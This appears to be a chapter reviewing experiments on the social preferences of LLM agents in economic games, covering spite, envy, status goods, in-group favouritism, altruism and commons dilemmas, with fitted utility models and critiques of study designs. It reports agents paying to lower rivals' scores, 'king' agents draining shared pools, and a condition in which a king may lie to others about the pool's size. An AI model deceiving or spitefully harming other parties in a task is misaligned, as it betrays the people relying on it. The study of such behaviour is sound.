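- A comparison in which only the payoffs change, by enough to make a different action best. If behaviour stays the same, the simulation can't say much about incentives.
- Separate results for each model, including at least one current model.
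- For any forecast about people, a comparison with human decisions in a similar situation.

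## Do LLM agents act out of spite, envy, status-seeking or generosity?

A persona can specify an agent's goals. Even without one, an agent's choices may depend on how the other players do, and it may share with them or try to beat or impress them. A designer needs to know how much weight LLM agents put on other players' points, and whether that weight stays the same across games.

### Envy and guilt in one formula

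Economists often describe such concerns with a utility function that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. If an agent receives x and the other player receives y, its utility is

x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0).

The envy parameter, α, is the utility the agent loses for each point it is behind. The guilt parameter, β, is the utility it loses for each point it is ahead. A payoff maximiser has α = β = 0.

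In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split a sum of money. If the responder accepts, both get the proposed amounts, and if it refuses, both get nothing. If the proposer offers $2 out of $10, a responder with α = 0.5 gets a utility of 2 − 0.5 × (8 − 2) = −1 from accepting and 0 from refusing, so it refuses and gives up $2. It would accept $3, because 3 − 0.5 × (7 − 3) = 1. A payoff maximiser would accept any positive offer.

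In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) fitted this function to models from 2023 and 2024. They first tested whether each of nine models could work out what both players would receive, and six passed. The models generally showed more guilt and less envy than people. They accepted lower offers than people do, which is closer to payoff maximisation, but as proposers they offered more than they needed to.

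These estimates are now mainly of historical interest. The guilt estimates were ambiguous even then, because a selfish proposer will also offer more if it expects low offers to be refused. GPT-4o's gift of $50 out of $100 is better evidence of generosity because the recipient could not refuse it. Llama 2 13B refused every offer, so its envy estimate was enormous. But if those offers included an even split, envy cannot explain why the model refused it, because the model would have received as much as the proposer.

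### Paying to lower a rival's score

*neuralFOMO* (Pungalia, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025) tested whether eight models would give up points to keep another model's score down. Each model chose among four options in each of three payoff tables. In the payoffs below, the model's own points come first.

| Option | First table | Second table | Third table |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 7 | 5, 7 | 5, 9 |
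| B | 4, 2 | 4, 1 | 4, 1 |
| C | 1, −1 | 2, −2 | 1, −2 |
| D | −3, −5 | −1, −6 | −3, −4 |

A payoff maximiser always picks A. If the model picks B instead, it gets 1 point less and its rival gets 5, 6 or 8 points less, depending on the table.

Each conversation had three turns. First, the model chose an option. The researchers then told it that it was ahead or behind, either slightly or by a lot, and let it switch. Finally, they told it which option its rival had picked and let it switch again. The researchers made up both the standings and the rival's choice. They ran 896 conversations for each table.

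The paper doesn't report how often models gave up points overall, but it describes what each model tended to do. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 chose B on every turn against every opponent in the first table, giving up a point each time to cut their rival's score by 5. GPT-5-mini usually started with B and switched to C when it was behind. Llama 4 Maverick went furthest, moving from B to C when behind in the second table and ending on D, where it accepted a loss of 1 so that its rival would lose 6. Grok-3-mini came closest to maximising its payoff, choosing A throughout the third table.

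Envy can explain a choice of B. In the first table, A is worth 5 − 2α and B is worth 4 − 2β, so B is better if α exceeds β by more than 0.5. But envy and guilt can't make C or D the best option in the first two tables, because B already puts the model ahead and earns it more points. Choosing C or D requires spite, which means valuing the rival's loss even when ahead. If the model's utility is its own points minus s times its rival's, it prefers B to A in the first table when s exceeds 1/5 and picks D in the second when s exceeds 3/4.

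The researchers' labels for the models are less reliable than the models' choices. They call Mistral Small cooperative for consistently choosing B, but Claude a rigid competitor for doing the same. They also say that the gap between the players in the first table is the same for every option, although A leaves the model 2 points behind and the others put it 2 points ahead. Some of the choices may also be mistakes. In an explanation that the paper gives as an example of envy, DeepSeek misreads scores of −3 for itself and −4 for its rival as putting the rival 1 point ahead.

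### A motive or an imitation of one?

A prompt that mentions rivalry may lead a model to write rivalrous text even if it has no lasting concern with its rivals. *neuralFOMO* does little to rule this out. Its prompt presents the game as an evaluation of LLMs, scored out of 100, and later messages tell the model whether it is ahead. A model could reasonably conclude that its task is to beat the other one. B would then be the sensible choice and wouldn't indicate spite. Claude, for example, called its small advantage "reasonable in a competitive evaluation". The researchers could have tested this explanation by telling some models that only their own total mattered.

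In the second half of the study, models imagined working alongside another AI that took the credit for their work or earned more, then rated their own envy and empathy. The instructions included "Be authentic, not corporate." Grok-3-mini's envy ratings were among the highest, although it had ignored its rival's score in the third points table. Llama 4 Maverick, the most destructive player earlier, was the most collaborative colleague by these ratings. The ratings clearly don't measure what drove the models' choices, and a designer should give more weight to the choices.

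### What spite does to an auction

Selfish bidders in a second-price auction do best by bidding their true values. A spiteful bidder has a reason to bid more, because a losing bid can set the price its rival pays.

Suppose there are two bidders, and each one's value for the item is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each maximises

(1 − a) × own profit − a × rival's profit,

where a = 0 is a selfish bidder and a = 1 is one that only wants to hurt its rival. *Non-Asymptotic Mean-Field Games* (2014) uses this weighting, while *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility* (2019) reverses the scale, so that 0 is the most spiteful.

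Let b(w) be what the rival bids when its value is w, and assume b rises with w. Our bidder has value v and bids b(z), the amount someone with value z would bid. It considers raising z by a tiny amount, dz.

With probability dz, this turns a loss into a win. The bidder gains a profit of v − b(z), and the rival misses out on a profit of z − b(z). With probability 1 − z, the bidder still loses, but the rival pays b′(z)dz more, where b′ is the slope of b. Weighting these effects and dividing by dz gives the net benefit of bidding more:

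(1 − a)(v − b(z)) + a(z − b(z)) + a(1 − z)b′(z).

In a symmetric equilibrium, both bidders use the same function b, and a bidder with value v does best by bidding b(v). The net benefit must therefore be zero at z = v, which gives

b(v) = v + a(1 − v)b′(v).

The only solution that stays finite as v approaches 1 is

b(v) = (v + a)/(1 + a).

Substituting this into the net benefit gives (1 − a)(v − z), which is positive when z is below v and negative when z is above v. So b(v) is the best bid for any a below 1.

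With a = 0.25, a bidder who values the item at 0.6 bids 0.85/1.25 = 0.68. If the rival bids 0.65, the spiteful bidder wins but pays 0.05 more than its value. It accepts this risk to make the rival pay more when the rival wins. Bidders with low values overbid most, because they are the most likely to lose. A bidder with a value of 0.2 bids 0.36, while one with a value of 0.9 bids 0.92.

Morgan and colleagues (2003) and Brandt and colleagues (2007) first worked out equilibria of this kind. According to *Bayesian Auctions with Friends and Foes* (2012), Brandt and colleagues also showed that when bidders are moderately spiteful, a second-price auction raises more revenue than a first-price auction, in which the winner pays its own bid. In the example above, the seller's average revenue rises from 0.33 with selfish bidders to 0.47 with spiteful ones.

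When both bidders are equally spiteful, the item still goes to whoever values it more, but when only one is spiteful, it may not. Against a selfish rival who bids truthfully, the spiteful bidder's best bid is (1 − a)v + a. In the example, the spiteful bidder values the item at 0.6 but bids 0.70, and so beats a rival who values it at 0.65. The spiteful bidder's best bid also depends on how its rival bids, so it has no dominant strategy, and the designer loses the main advantage of the second-price format.

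A bidder that would never give up money to hurt a rival can still hurt one for free. *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents* (2025) calls a mechanism spite-free incentive compatible if, when everyone bids truthfully, no bidder can lower another's payoff without lowering its own. Second-price auctions fail this test. If two bidders value an item at 0.4 and 0.9 and both bid truthfully, the winner pays 0.4. The loser could have doubled that price by bidding 0.8, at no cost to itself.

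None of the LLM studies described here tested spite in an auction, but the points game allows a rough estimate of how large it might be. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also kept choosing B in the second table. If its choices in both tables reflected spite of this linear form, s would lie between 1/5 and 2/3 and a between 1/6 and 2/5. In an auction between two such bidders, one who valued the item at 0.6 would bid between 0.66 and 0.71. But if Claude was envious, or thought its task was to win, this estimate does not apply to its bids.

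### Handbags and first dates

An agent seeking status also compares itself with others, but it gives up money to impress them. In *A Generative Model of Conspicuous Consumption and Status Signaling*, Cross, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with 50 buyers from Los Angeles, all run by Gemma-3-27B. Over five days, the agents bid for food, gadgets, clothes and accessories. In the social version, each agent also went on a first date every day. It read a description of one item its date was wearing, such as a Rolex, and the two talked for 80 turns. The researchers ran each version ten times.

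| Status goods as a share of purchases | With dates | Without dates |
|---|---|---|
| Real brands | 35% | 21% |
| Invented brands | 29% | 18% |
| Real brands at fixed prices | 48% | not tested |

Agents bought more status goods when they had a social life, though they also bought a fair number without one. The effect remained with invented brands, such as the Serrurier Juliette handbag, so familiarity with names like Chanel and Rolex cannot be its only cause. But the invented goods had similar descriptions and prices to the real ones, so a model could still recognise them as luxuries.

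In the version with dates, agents wanted more of one collectible doll as its price rose. This could mean that they valued it for being expensive or that growing demand pushed up the price. The researchers therefore froze all prices at their starting levels, and purchases of status goods went up. They conclude that demand comes from social exposure and does not depend on high prices. The result shows that demand can grow without rising prices, but a designer handbag is expensive even at its starting price, so agents may still have treated the cost as a sign of status.

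It's also unclear whether the agents wanted to be admired. On a date, an agent is seen, sees what someone else is wearing, and usually talks about fashion, which came up in about 86% of dating episodes. Any of these could increase its interest in luxury goods. Cross and colleagues favour imitation as the explanation, and built their agents around it. Before acting, each agent answers the question of what "a person like me" does in such a situation. It would help separate imitation from a desire to be seen if some agents saw their dates' clothes but were told that nobody would see their own.

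Dates had similar effects on choices that had little to do with shopping. Agents reposted politically charged videos 42% of the time with dates and 29% without. They chose a large public donation, rather than a small anonymous one or none, 35% of the time with dates and 26% without. A mechanism that publishes who contributed might therefore get more from such agents than one that keeps contributions private, even with the same payoffs.

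### Moving house for the common good

Li, Jia and Zhao (2025), in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, looked for generosity in a simulated city with 225 residents and nine blocks, each with room for 50 people. Residents are happiest when their block is half full. Their utility is twice the block's density up to that point and 1.5 minus the density beyond it, so they prefer a block that is slightly too full to one that is slightly too empty.

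If a resident moves from a block of 30 people, who each have a utility of 0.9, to a block of 20, who each have 0.8, her own utility falls to 0.84. The 29 people she leaves behind gain 0.02 each and her 20 new neighbours gain 0.04 each, for a total of 1.38. The researchers call this an altruistic sacrifice. A resident who moves the other way gains 0.08 and lowers everyone else's total utility by 1.36.

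The table gives the shares of actions that the researchers classed as altruistic and egoistic. In some runs, residents could also post and like messages on a public board.

| Model | Altruistic / egoistic without board (%) | Altruistic / egoistic with board (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 0.3 / 14.5 | 2.7 / 12.7 |
| o3-mini | 0.0 / 54.5 | 0.0 / 33.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0 / 0.0 | 22.7 / 14.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31.2 / 6.2 | 6.2 / 5.5 |
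| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.9 / 22.2 | 53.8 / 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8 / 0.0 | 63.6 / 0.0 |

Cities of DeepSeek or Gemini residents always reached the best possible distribution, with 25 people in every block. Cities of o3-mini residents ended with about 86% of the maximum total utility. Li and colleagues conclude that some models are inherently altruistic and others are egoists that learn altruism from the board.

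That conclusion looks too strong. The prompt told every resident to consider both their own utility and the city's total, so a resident who made a sacrifice was following instructions. The models differed in how they balanced the two aims, but this doesn't show what they would do if the prompt didn't mention the city's total. The sacrifices were also small relative to the gain for others. In the example, a resident would move if she gave other people's utility just over 4% of the weight of her own. "Altruistic" also includes moves that helped the city without lowering the mover's own utility.

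The board's effect was less consistent than the paper suggests, since DeepSeek-V3.1's share of altruistic moves fell sharply and Qwen's share of egoistic moves rose. Some of these percentages may also be based on very few moves. For example, Gemini's figures without the board (53.8% altruistic and 38.5% good for both the resident and the city) would equal 7 and 5 moves out of 13.

### Fitting a payoff function to cooperation

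Instead of sorting agents into egoists and altruists, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, tried to write down what they were maximising. Their function for an agent is

own payoff + θ × others' payoffs − (γ/2) × the sum of squared differences between its action and each of theirs.

Here θ measures concern for others, and γ measures how much the agent dislikes acting differently from them. The agent has to estimate the others' payoffs, and usually assumes they are like its own.

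In one game, two Gemini Pro agents act as firms that each choose a quantity to produce. A firm that produces x while its rival produces y earns x(15 − x − y). At the Nash equilibrium, both firms produce 5 and earn 25 each. If both cut back to 3.75, each earns about 28.

The agents started with an output of 5 each. One cut its output to 4 in the second round, and by the fifth both had reached 3.75. To estimate θ, the researchers assumed each action was the best one under their function. With γ = 0, this gives θ = (15 − 2x − y)/y. That cut to 4 against a rival producing 5 implies θ = 0.4. When both produce 3.75, θ = 1, as though each valued the other's profit as much as its own.

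This apparent generosity faded near the end of the game. θ fell to 0.6 for one agent in the ninth round and to 0 for the other in the tenth and final round, when that agent chose the output that maximised its own profit. An agent that valued its rival's profit would have no reason to stop cooperating in the last round. It seems more likely that the agents cooperated because doing so raised their own profits while future rounds remained, so θ describes a strategy more than a preference. In a related game about sharing a resource, the prompt told agents to bid low, match a low bid and punish exploitation. If the firms received similar advice, they cooperated partly because they were told to.

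The two parameters are also difficult to tell apart. When the researchers made one firm raise its output to 5.625, the other responded with 5, slightly more than the 4.69 that would have earned it the most. The extra output reduced its own profit by about 0.1 and its rival's by nearly 1.8. The researchers set θ to zero and concluded that γ = 1, meaning that the agent wanted to match its rival. But γ = 0 with θ = −0.11, which would mean mild spite, fits equally well, because one choice cannot determine two parameters. The two readings give a designer different predictions. If the rival cut its output to 3.75, an agent with θ = 0 and γ = 1 would stay at 5, while one with γ = 0 and θ = −0.11 would raise its output to about 5.8.

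### Favouring one's own group

Agents may also be generous to only some players. Earlier studies found that LLMs favour members of their own group even when the groups are arbitrary. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) tested whether this is a lasting preference, using 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models. The experiment controls for imitation better than the others described here, because it varies what the agents have seen while keeping the decision the same.

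Eight agents belong to two groups with names such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divides 10 points between one member of each group, and everyone sees a log of what they gave and received. An agent then makes several separate test decisions. In the costless version, it must give away all 10 points. In the costly version, it may keep some or all of them.

The first two columns below show how much a group label, without any history, increased the gap between the points an agent gave its own group and the points it gave the other. The last three columns show the gap itself, from tests in which Chen replaced the ten rounds with a scripted history and hid the group labels during the test, and in which giving reduced the agent's own payoff. A negative gap means the agent favoured the other group.

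| Model | Label alone, costless | Label alone, costly | Each group favoured itself | Everyone split evenly | Own group favoured the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 7.21 | 0.85 | −5.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 |
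| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 |

Among the OpenAI models that reacted to the label, its typical effect dropped from about 6 points to about 2 once giving reduced the agent's own payoff. This resembles the problem with rivalry prompts. If an agent has nothing to lose and the recipients differ only in their group names, the names are almost an instruction on how to choose. Researchers will probably overestimate social motives if they test them in settings where agents lose nothing by acting on them.

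The scripted histories had a much larger effect. Most models favoured their own group after seeing each group favour itself, treated both groups almost equally after seeing even splits, and favoured the other group after seeing their own group do so. A fixed preference for one's own group cannot explain this reversal, and Chen concludes that the agents conform to the behaviour they observed. Opus 5.5 is a partial exception, since it copied generosity towards the other group but hardly any favouritism towards its own.

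The agents also took account of how individuals had treated them. Chen gave them a history in which each group favoured itself, but one member of their own group had been stingy to them and one outsider had been generous. Eleven of the OpenAI models gave more to the outsider, while the four smallest still favoured their own group.

Some agents also spent on appearances, as Cross and colleagues' shoppers did. After a member of its group won a tournament, GPT-6 Astra spent a point to display the group's badge 79% of the time, and it never did so in the control condition. Nearly all agents running on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models spent a point to publicly disown a member who had cheated. Claude Haiku 4.5 always disowned the cheater, Sonnet 5.5 did so 12% of the time, and Opus 5.5 never did. Spending these points earned the agents none in return, so a payoff maximiser would not have done it.

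In the weaker models, the size of the history effect depends on the prompt's wording. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose removed the effect in GPT-4.1-mini. Chen therefore makes the strong form of her claim only for nine models that favoured their own group under all four wordings she tried.

In a governance simulation, the early rounds may matter as much as the choice of model. Left to themselves, GPT-6 Astra agents split their points evenly from the start, so they only ever saw even splits, and they never favoured their own group. But the same model strongly favoured its own group after reading a history of favouritism. Its generosity in the first setting would have predicted its behaviour in the second very poorly.

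## Are reasoning models closer to payoff maximisers?

GPT-4o, which made many of the generous choices described so far, answers without a separate reasoning stage. Reasoning models are LLMs trained to produce a long chain of intermediate reasoning before they answer. This training should make an agent better at finding the action with the highest payoff, but it need not make maximising payoff the agent's goal. Several experiments compare the two kinds of model, and their results seem at first to conflict.

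### GPT-4o and o3-mini in three short games

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, used three games that other researchers had already run with 112 people. The first is a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. The second is a trust game in which an investor can hand money to a trustee, who receives a larger sum and either shares it or keeps nearly all of it. The third is a version of the ultimatum game in which the proposer can offer only an even split or one uneven split in its own favour, and both players end up with 10 points if the responder refuses.

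Each game came in six versions with different payoffs, and GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini answered each version 50 times. Each model gave its choice in each role and an estimate of how likely the other player was to cooperate.

| Share of choices (%) | Humans | GPT-4o | o3-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate when moving first | 30 | 97 | 1 | 2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate after cooperation | 31 | 98 | 1 | 1 |
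| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate after defection | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Trust game: invest | 44 | 97 | 0 | 1 |
| Trust game: share the money | 33 | 95 | 0 | 0 |
| Ultimatum game: offer an even split | 51 | 96 | 2 | 1 |
| Ultimatum game: accept an uneven split | 91 | 92 | 100 | 100 |

The second player's choices are the most informative because that player already knows what the first player did. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player who answers cooperation with cooperation gets 45 points, and one who defects gets 90. GPT-4o cooperated 90% of the time, giving up 45 points each time.

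GPT-4o's first moves are harder to interpret. It predicted that 67% of partners would return its cooperation, and given that prediction, cooperating first also maximised its expected payoff in three of the six versions. In one of them, the expected payoff was about 57 points for cooperating and 47 for defecting. The two reasoning models predicted that almost nobody would cooperate, so defecting was their best reply.

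GPT-4o hardly responded to the payoffs. As first mover, it cooperated between 94% and 100% of the time across versions, while people cooperated between 18% and 43% of the time. Lu and colleagues call the reasoning models "incentive-sensitive", but those models' choices barely changed either. Given the models' beliefs, the best action was the same in every version, so these games can't show whether o3-mini would switch if another action had a higher payoff.

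The comparison also isn't entirely fair, because GPT-4o had to answer within 20 characters and so could not work through the payoffs in writing. Its one sign of strategic behaviour, refusing to cooperate with a defector, depended on the prompt. GPT-4o cooperated after a defection 2% of the time with the instructions Lu and colleagues had adapted, but 95% of the time when they used the original instructions for human subjects.

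### Training GPT-4o to be rational

Lu and colleagues then tried to turn GPT-4o into a payoff maximiser. It kept cooperating at high rates even when the prompt described it as purely self-interested, so they fine-tuned it on a small set of examples.

The 400 examples were all prisoner's dilemmas, each with a worked solution. In one, both players get 81 if they cooperate and 38 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 90 and its partner 34. The solution assumes the other player behaves like an average human, who cooperates 28% of the time after a cooperation and 11% of the time after a defection. Cooperating first then yields an average of 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.16, and defecting first yields 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.72. The "rational" answer is therefore to cooperate when moving first and defect when moving second.

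The fine-tuned agent always cooperated when it moved first and never when it moved second, even in the version where its own stated beliefs implied about 28 points for cooperating first and about 50 for defecting. Lu and colleagues suspect the training set, because they had favoured examples that distinguish a selfish player from other types, and in many of those cooperating first pays best. In the other two games, the agent shared the trust money 55% of the time and refused 44% of uneven splits. It refused every offer of 15 points, although refusing left it with 10. They describe this agent as payoff-maximising in most scenarios, but o3-mini came much closer to maximising payoffs without this training.

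A second agent learned "moral" preferences based on Kant's idea of acting only on rules that everyone could follow. Its utility gives equal weight to its expected payoff and to the payoff it would get if the other player used the same strategy. These preferences don't always favour cooperation. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 45 each, while a lone defector gets 90 and its partner 10. If everyone defected when moving first and cooperated when moving second, each player would average 50, because the two roles are equally likely. One version of the moral agent did this in all 50 sessions, and in most other versions of the game it cooperated.

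The moral training did not carry over well to a simulated market in which two copies of a model set prices for 300 rounds. The one-round Nash equilibrium price was 1.47, and the monopoly price was 1.93.

| Average price in the last 20 rounds | Prompt stressing long-run profit | Prompt stressing competition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Rational agent | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Moral agent | 1.64 | 1.44 |

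Lu and colleagues interpret the moral agent's low prices as consistent with its Kantian preferences, but the utility function they trained it on implies higher prices. If both firms charge the same price, each earns most at 1.93, so a seller who cares about what would happen if its rival did the same should charge more than the equilibrium price. The function gives weight only to the seller's profit, not to customers. With three runs per pairing, the differences may also be partly due to chance.

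### Choosing whether to live under sanctions

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, compared reasoning models with other models in a longer game. Each agent decides how many of its 20 tokens to put into a common pot, which grows by a factor of 1.6 before the group divides it equally. As in the earlier common-pot games, an agent gets back less than one token for each token it contributes.

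Before contributing, each agent picks one of two groups for the round. One group has no sanctions, and members of the other can spend tokens from a separate supply to reward or punish one another. Each token spent on punishment takes three from the target, and each token spent on a reward gives the target one.

The non-reasoning model Llama-3.3-70B contributed an average of 18.7 tokens and joined the group with sanctions up to 99% of the time. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4 tokens and joined that group 28% of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models from the o1 and o3 series contributed roughly 40% of their tokens on average.

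The researchers sorted the models by how their contributions changed over the rounds:

- Increasingly cooperative models reached high contributions and stayed there. Most were not reasoning models, and nearly all of them settled in the group with sanctions, where they rewarded contributors more than they punished free riders. GPT-4o-mini cooperated without settling there.
- Increasingly defecting models contributed less and less, and left the group with sanctions as they did so.
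- Unstable models swung between cooperating and defecting.
- A last set kept contributing about the same amount throughout, whatever happened around them.

The reasoning models mostly fell outside the cooperative type. One o1-mini agent noted that the others had been contributing about ten tokens and concluded that it would earn most by contributing nothing, which is correct for a single round. Llama wrote that contributing everything would maximise the project's earnings and therefore its own payoff. This is wrong for a single round without sanctions but might be right in a group that rewards contributors, so Llama's contributions are not clear evidence of generosity.

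Despite free riding, the reasoning models earned less, both as groups and as individual agents. Their average contribution of 40% was closer than Llama's to the zero that would maximise a one-round payoff, but still well above it.

### Better models kept more fish

The results from GovSim's fishery, where five agents share a lake and talk after each month's catch, seem to show the reverse. Piatti and colleagues also wrote two scenarios with the same arithmetic, one about shepherds sharing a pasture and one about factories polluting a river, and ran each of the three five times per model.

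In 2024, groups of GPT-4o agents kept the resource going for all twelve months in 8 of these 15 runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 7, GPT-4 Turbo in 6, Qwen-110B in 3 and GPT-4 in only 1. Eight other models, including GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet, never did. More capable models did better, although none was a reasoning model in the later sense of the term.

Two findings suggest that the stronger models survived because they understood the situation better. Models that were better at working out what other agents believed sustained the resource longer (a correlation of 0.83), and agents overused the resource less when they could talk, which they did mostly to negotiate. But survival was fragile, and the survival rate for a group of four GPT-4o agents fell from 53% to 33% when a newcomer that sought only its own profit joined.

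Better models took less in one social dilemma, and reasoning models gave less in another. Both results could come from agents getting better at maximising their payoffs.

### When restraint pays

Suppose each of the five fishers takes 10 tons a month, and all of them will empty the lake as soon as anyone takes more. A fisher who breaks the agreement can take the 60 tons the others leave, but only once. Keeping the agreement therefore yields more fish if the fisher expects more than six months of fishing. A purely selfish agent that plans this far ahead, and trusts the others to do the same, will conserve the fish.

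Now suppose that everyone knows month twelve is the last. No one has a reason to leave fish in the lake that month, so the five take everything and get a fifth each on average. In month eleven, a ton left in the water becomes two tons, but the fisher who left it can expect only 0.4 tons of that, so he does better to take it now. The same argument applies to each earlier month in turn. Five selfish agents who use this reasoning, called backward induction, empty the lake in the first month and get 20 tons each, which is what the weakest models in GovSim got.

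GovSim asks fishers to optimise their income over many months. This wording gives no end date, so the first argument probably fits better than the second.

The common pot works similarly, except that tokens don't reproduce. Each contribution is divided up immediately, so a selfish agent gains from it later only if it leads others to contribute. If agents know which round is last, a selfish agent has no such reason to contribute in that round or, by backward induction, in any earlier one. If agents keep the tokens they don't spend, backward induction also rules out sanctions, because a selfish agent won't spend tokens to punish someone in the last round.

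Even a selfish agent might contribute if the game has no known end. In a group of four that contributes everything, each member earns 32 tokens a round. A free rider earns 44 in the first round, but only 20 in each later round if the others respond by contributing nothing. It gains 12 tokens once and then loses 12 every round, so cooperating earns more as long as another round is more likely than not.

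Whether an agent cooperates therefore depends on whether it expects a long future and expects others to respond to what it does. Reasoning helps an agent work this out, which can lead to more cooperation in an open-ended fishery and less in a game that is about to end. Neither result is strong evidence of what the models value. A group that saves its fish may be selfish and far-sighted, and a free rider may have concluded, rightly or wrongly, that nobody would reward its contributions.

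### Switching reasoning on and off

Comparing Llama with o1-mini doesn't show whether reasoning caused the difference in their behaviour, because the two also differ in size, developer and much of their training. Rehm ran a better controlled test in September 2026, comparing the same models with and without extended reasoning in the version of GovSim where agents write and vote on their own laws.

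His lakes differ in how many fish they can hold. The abundant lake yields 50 tons a round without shrinking, and the five agents together need 35 to survive. The scarce lake declines until it yields only 28, enough for four agents. The table shows how often a group lasted all twelve rounds without anyone starving. Expelled members don't count as starved.

| Groups surviving without starvation (%) | Abundant, no laws | Abundant, with laws | Scarce, with laws | Scarce, with laws and extended reasoning |
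|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60 | 100 | 20 | 40 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 80 | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 100 | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 60 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 60 | 100 | 0 | 40 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All models | 52.5 | 75.0 | 2.5 | 27.5 |

Each model's figure comes from only five runs, so the averages are more reliable than the figures for individual models. Even the overall benefit of laws in the abundant lake is uncertain, because it loses statistical significance after correction for the number of tests.

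Extended reasoning raised survival in the scarce lake from 2.5% to 27.5%. Groups also overfished in 35% of rounds instead of 58%, and passed nearly three times as many laws. But runs with Qwen 3.5 Flash lasted 2.8 rounds on average with extended reasoning, down from 10.4 without it.

With extended reasoning, all eleven successful groups survived by reducing their membership rather than by becoming more generous. Without it, agents often proposed laws to expel someone but passed only 1.6% of those whose ballot named the agent to be expelled. In the scarce lake, most of these bills would have expelled at least two agents at once, more than the final yield required.

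The votes were partly self-interested. Qwen 3.5 122B supported its own bill 85% of the time when the bill turned out to expel someone else, and 3% when it expelled Qwen itself. But agents that a bill would have spared voted for it only 18% of the time. A payoff maximiser in their position would usually vote yes, because having fewer agents to feed improved its own chances.

Their reluctance depended heavily on what the ballot showed. Rehm took one law from a run and changed only when it would take effect. Agents approved the law 8% of the time when it expelled a named agent at once, and 55% of the time when the expulsion came in a later round and the ballot named nobody. The gap remained when voters saw the full program, and most of them mentioned the expulsion when explaining their votes. Postponing the expulsion should matter much less than this to an agent that compares its chances of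 survival under each law.

GPT-5.4 Mini's results also show that conserving fish is different from maximising payoff. In the abundant lake without laws, its agents caught an average of exactly seven tons each per round, the minimum they needed to survive, although they could have taken ten each without shrinking the stock. The group had a perfect survival score, but its agents passed up an average of 36 tons each over twelve rounds.

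### Kings who ruin themselves

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gave one agent more power than the rest. Four agents share a pool of $120. After each round the remaining money doubles, up to the $120 limit, but the pool collapses if less than $12 remains. In each of twelve rounds, an agent earns a third of what it takes out plus a quarter of what everyone leaves in. The agents do not talk to each other, and the prompt includes the number of rounds remaining.

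In the equal version, all four choose at once and can take up to $30 each. A "boss" has the same limit but chooses last, after seeing what the other three took. A "king" also chooses last and can take everything that is left. In the final version, the king announces the size of the pool to the others and may lie about it.

| Groups lasting all 12 rounds (%) | Equal power | Boss | King | King who can lie |
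|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The high survival rates under equal power aren't comparable with GovSim's. Taking another $3 earns an agent one point but reduces the shared part of its payoff by 0.75, so it gains only a quarter of a point. In GovSim, an agent keeps all the fish it catches and gets nothing that month for the fish it leaves.

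A selfish king should protect the pool almost to the end, provided the others don't overdraw it first, so selfishness alone doesn't explain why the kings destroyed it. Suppose the other three take $15 each, their fair share of what the pool can sustain, leaving $75. A king who takes all of it earns 25 points and ends the game. A king who takes only $15 earns 5 points from that and 15 from the $60 left behind, and the pool refills. If he does this for eleven rounds and takes everything in the twelfth, he earns 245 points. He also has a stronger reason to hold back than GovSim's fishers do, since nobody can take the money he leaves until it has doubled.

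In the runs that Borah examines in detail, the GPT-4o and o3 kings behaved roughly like this, taking little in the early rounds and a large share in the last. The o4-mini kings took 90% of what remained in an average round, and their games lasted 1.2 rounds. The four agents in o4-mini's groups earned 54 points together, compared with 953 in GPT-4o's groups, so o4-mini wasn't maximising its payoff over twelve rounds.

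Borah separately asked six of the models to choose between taking the maximum at once and following a sustainable strategy that earned more in total. Each model answered between 92% and 96% of the questions correctly. A model can evidently identify the best strategy when the question sets it out, yet fail to use it in the game. This weakens the assumption that a model that passes a test of economic reasoning will act on that reasoning.

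The experiment is less useful for comparing reasoning models with non-reasoning ones. Borah told every agent to reason before answering, and he classed GPT-5 as a non-reasoning model although OpenAI built it to reason. The two models he classed as reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, had very different results.

### Does the pattern hold for models from 2026?

In one-round games with a dominant strategy, newer models mostly choose it. Grok 4.20 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both from 2026, did so in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, where GPT-4o was again the exception. Lu and colleagues found a matching difference between GPT-4o and the o-series models, so GPT-4o's generosity is probably a poor guide to how a current model would play such a game.

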